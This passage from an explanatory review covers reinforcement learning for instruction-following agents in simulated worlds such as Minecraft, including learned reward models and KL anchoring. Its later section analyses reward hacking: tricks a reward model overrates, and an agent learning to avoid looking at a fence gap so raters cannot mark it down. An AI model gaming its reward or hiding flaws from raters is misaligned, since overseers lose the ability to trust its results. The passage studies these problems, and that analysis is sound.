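It is harder to say whether the agent got better at fine conditions. When the team collected episodes of people interacting with agents, it prompted some setters to use colours, positions, "not", or words like "all" and "none", so many instructions contained qualifiers. But setters gave only one yes-or-no verdict per interaction. An agent presumably had to get both the colour and the place right to pass, so an 89% success rate suggests it didn't often get either wrong. The rate doesn't show which conditions the agent missed when it failed, or whether it knocked things over when it succeeded.

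The paper includes an example of the reward model detecting a wrong detail. After a person asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and fell when it grabbed a red one.

### Reinforcement learning on 100,000 Minecraft tasks

In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a cloned Minecraft agent of the ROCKET-2 type, which takes a picture with an outlined target as its goal. They generated about 100,000 tasks by choosing random places, objects and camera angles. The simulator provided the reward by detecting whether the agent had affected the target.

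Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average success rate from 7% to 28%. Its success at shooting animals with a bow rose from under 1% to 28%, so reinforcement learning can make a skill much more common even when the clone almost never showed it. On a separate set of tests, the agent succeeded in 48% of attempts when it couldn't see the target at the start, while most of the other agents failed. The improvement carried over to other simulated worlds and to a small robot car, whose success at finding a ball rose by up to 41%.

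These results don't show that the agent follows written conditions better, because its goals were pictures. When the team gave the same training to STEVE-1, which takes text, its success stayed near zero. Cai and colleagues attribute this to language giving little guidance when the target is far away or hidden. Alternatively, STEVE-1 may have succeeded too rarely at the start for reinforcement learning to improve it. Agents without any cloning failed in the same way.

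The tests didn't score side conditions either. The reward depends on what happens to the target, so an agent that breaks down a villager's fence to reach a cow could earn as much as one that walks around it. The robot car sometimes hit obstacles on its way.

### Satisfying the score and not the description

Critics object that learned rewards bring back the problem that BASALT's tasks were meant to avoid. The reward model is still a formula, even if nobody wrote it by hand, and reinforcement learning will find behaviour that the formula scores too highly.

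In 2022 the DeepMind team trained one agent on the scripted checks for six simple tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly with people. Scripted checks can also misjudge an agent for reasons unrelated to its ability. In 2021 the team noted that a program expecting the answer "blue" would fail an agent that said "sky blue", and that correcting the check for counting could change scores by up to 30%.

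A different weakness of learned scores is that they can be less accurate on agents' episodes than on human ones. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes a network trained on human episodes to predict whether judges would call an attempt a success. The average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures was 82% for human episodes but only 62% for the best agent's episodes. Guessing would give 50%. A reward model trained mostly on competent people may not recognise the strange ways an agent fails, and the agent's behaviour keeps changing during reinforcement learning.

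One reply is to use the demonstrations as an anchor. Training then maximises the reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the cloned one. In the simplest case, where the agent chooses between whole attempts, the best policy multiplies the clone's odds of a behaviour by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward it earns. The table assumes that everything else earns the same reward:

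| Behaviour | Share in the clone | Extra reward | Share if β = 1 | Share if β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the gate | 10% | 1 | 23% | 86% |
| A trick that the reward model overrates slightly | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.0003% | 0.005% |
| A trick that it overrates greatly | 0.0001% | 5 | 0.015% | 99.8% |

The anchor lets a useful habit become common while keeping out tricks that no demonstrator would try, unless the reward model greatly overrates one of them. A stronger anchor blocks even those tricks, but it also limits improvement on the gate. Either way, the anchor makes it harder for the agent to learn rules that the clone missed, such as removing a stray, if the clone almost never does it.

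Experiments show that anchors help, but not that they prevent this kind of cheating. Cai and colleagues found that their agent's performance collapsed late in training without the penalty. Their reward came from the simulator, not a learned model, so the anchor was probably preserving skills learned through cloning. Abramson and colleagues needed the KL penalty only for the part of the policy that controls when the agent speaks, but they kept training on demonstrations throughout.

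Another approach is to score each condition separately, because a single verdict hides trade-offs. If a judge prefers a neat pen without a gate to an ugly one with a gate, the reward model learns that gates matter less than looks. BASALT's judges have already supplied suitable labels. In 2022 they made 914 comparisons on the pen task and answered six questions about each of the two videos, which gives about 11,000 answers, though many concern the same videos. A developer could train one small model per question.

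If the six scores were simply added up, an agent that stood still would pass the question about harm and earn a sixth of the reward. Multiplying the total by the enclosure score would fix this, because an agent that built no pen would earn nothing. The weights would still matter. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a language model for meeting separate constraints, and it met more of them but neglected the question it was asked.

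The remaining option is to keep collecting human feedback as the agent improves. Abramson and colleagues warn that a reward model is reliable only for behaviour close to what its raters saw. They tried repeated feedback on instructions to build a tower, often from particular objects or in a particular place. They collected 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, trained a new agent on the feedback, then collected 66,000 more with that one and trained again. Each round produced a better agent, and the agent from the second round scored higher than people did on a set of tower-building tests. This is good evidence for repeated feedback on one task, but no BASALT team could have collected that much feedback.

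Even careful raters can reward the wrong behavior if they can't see its flaws. DeepMind's raters watched each episode from the solver's first-person view. In Minecraft, a judge who watches the agent's screen can't mark down a gap in the far side of the fence if the agent never looks there. An agent trained on such judgments would have some incentive to close the gap, but also some incentive to avoid looking at it.
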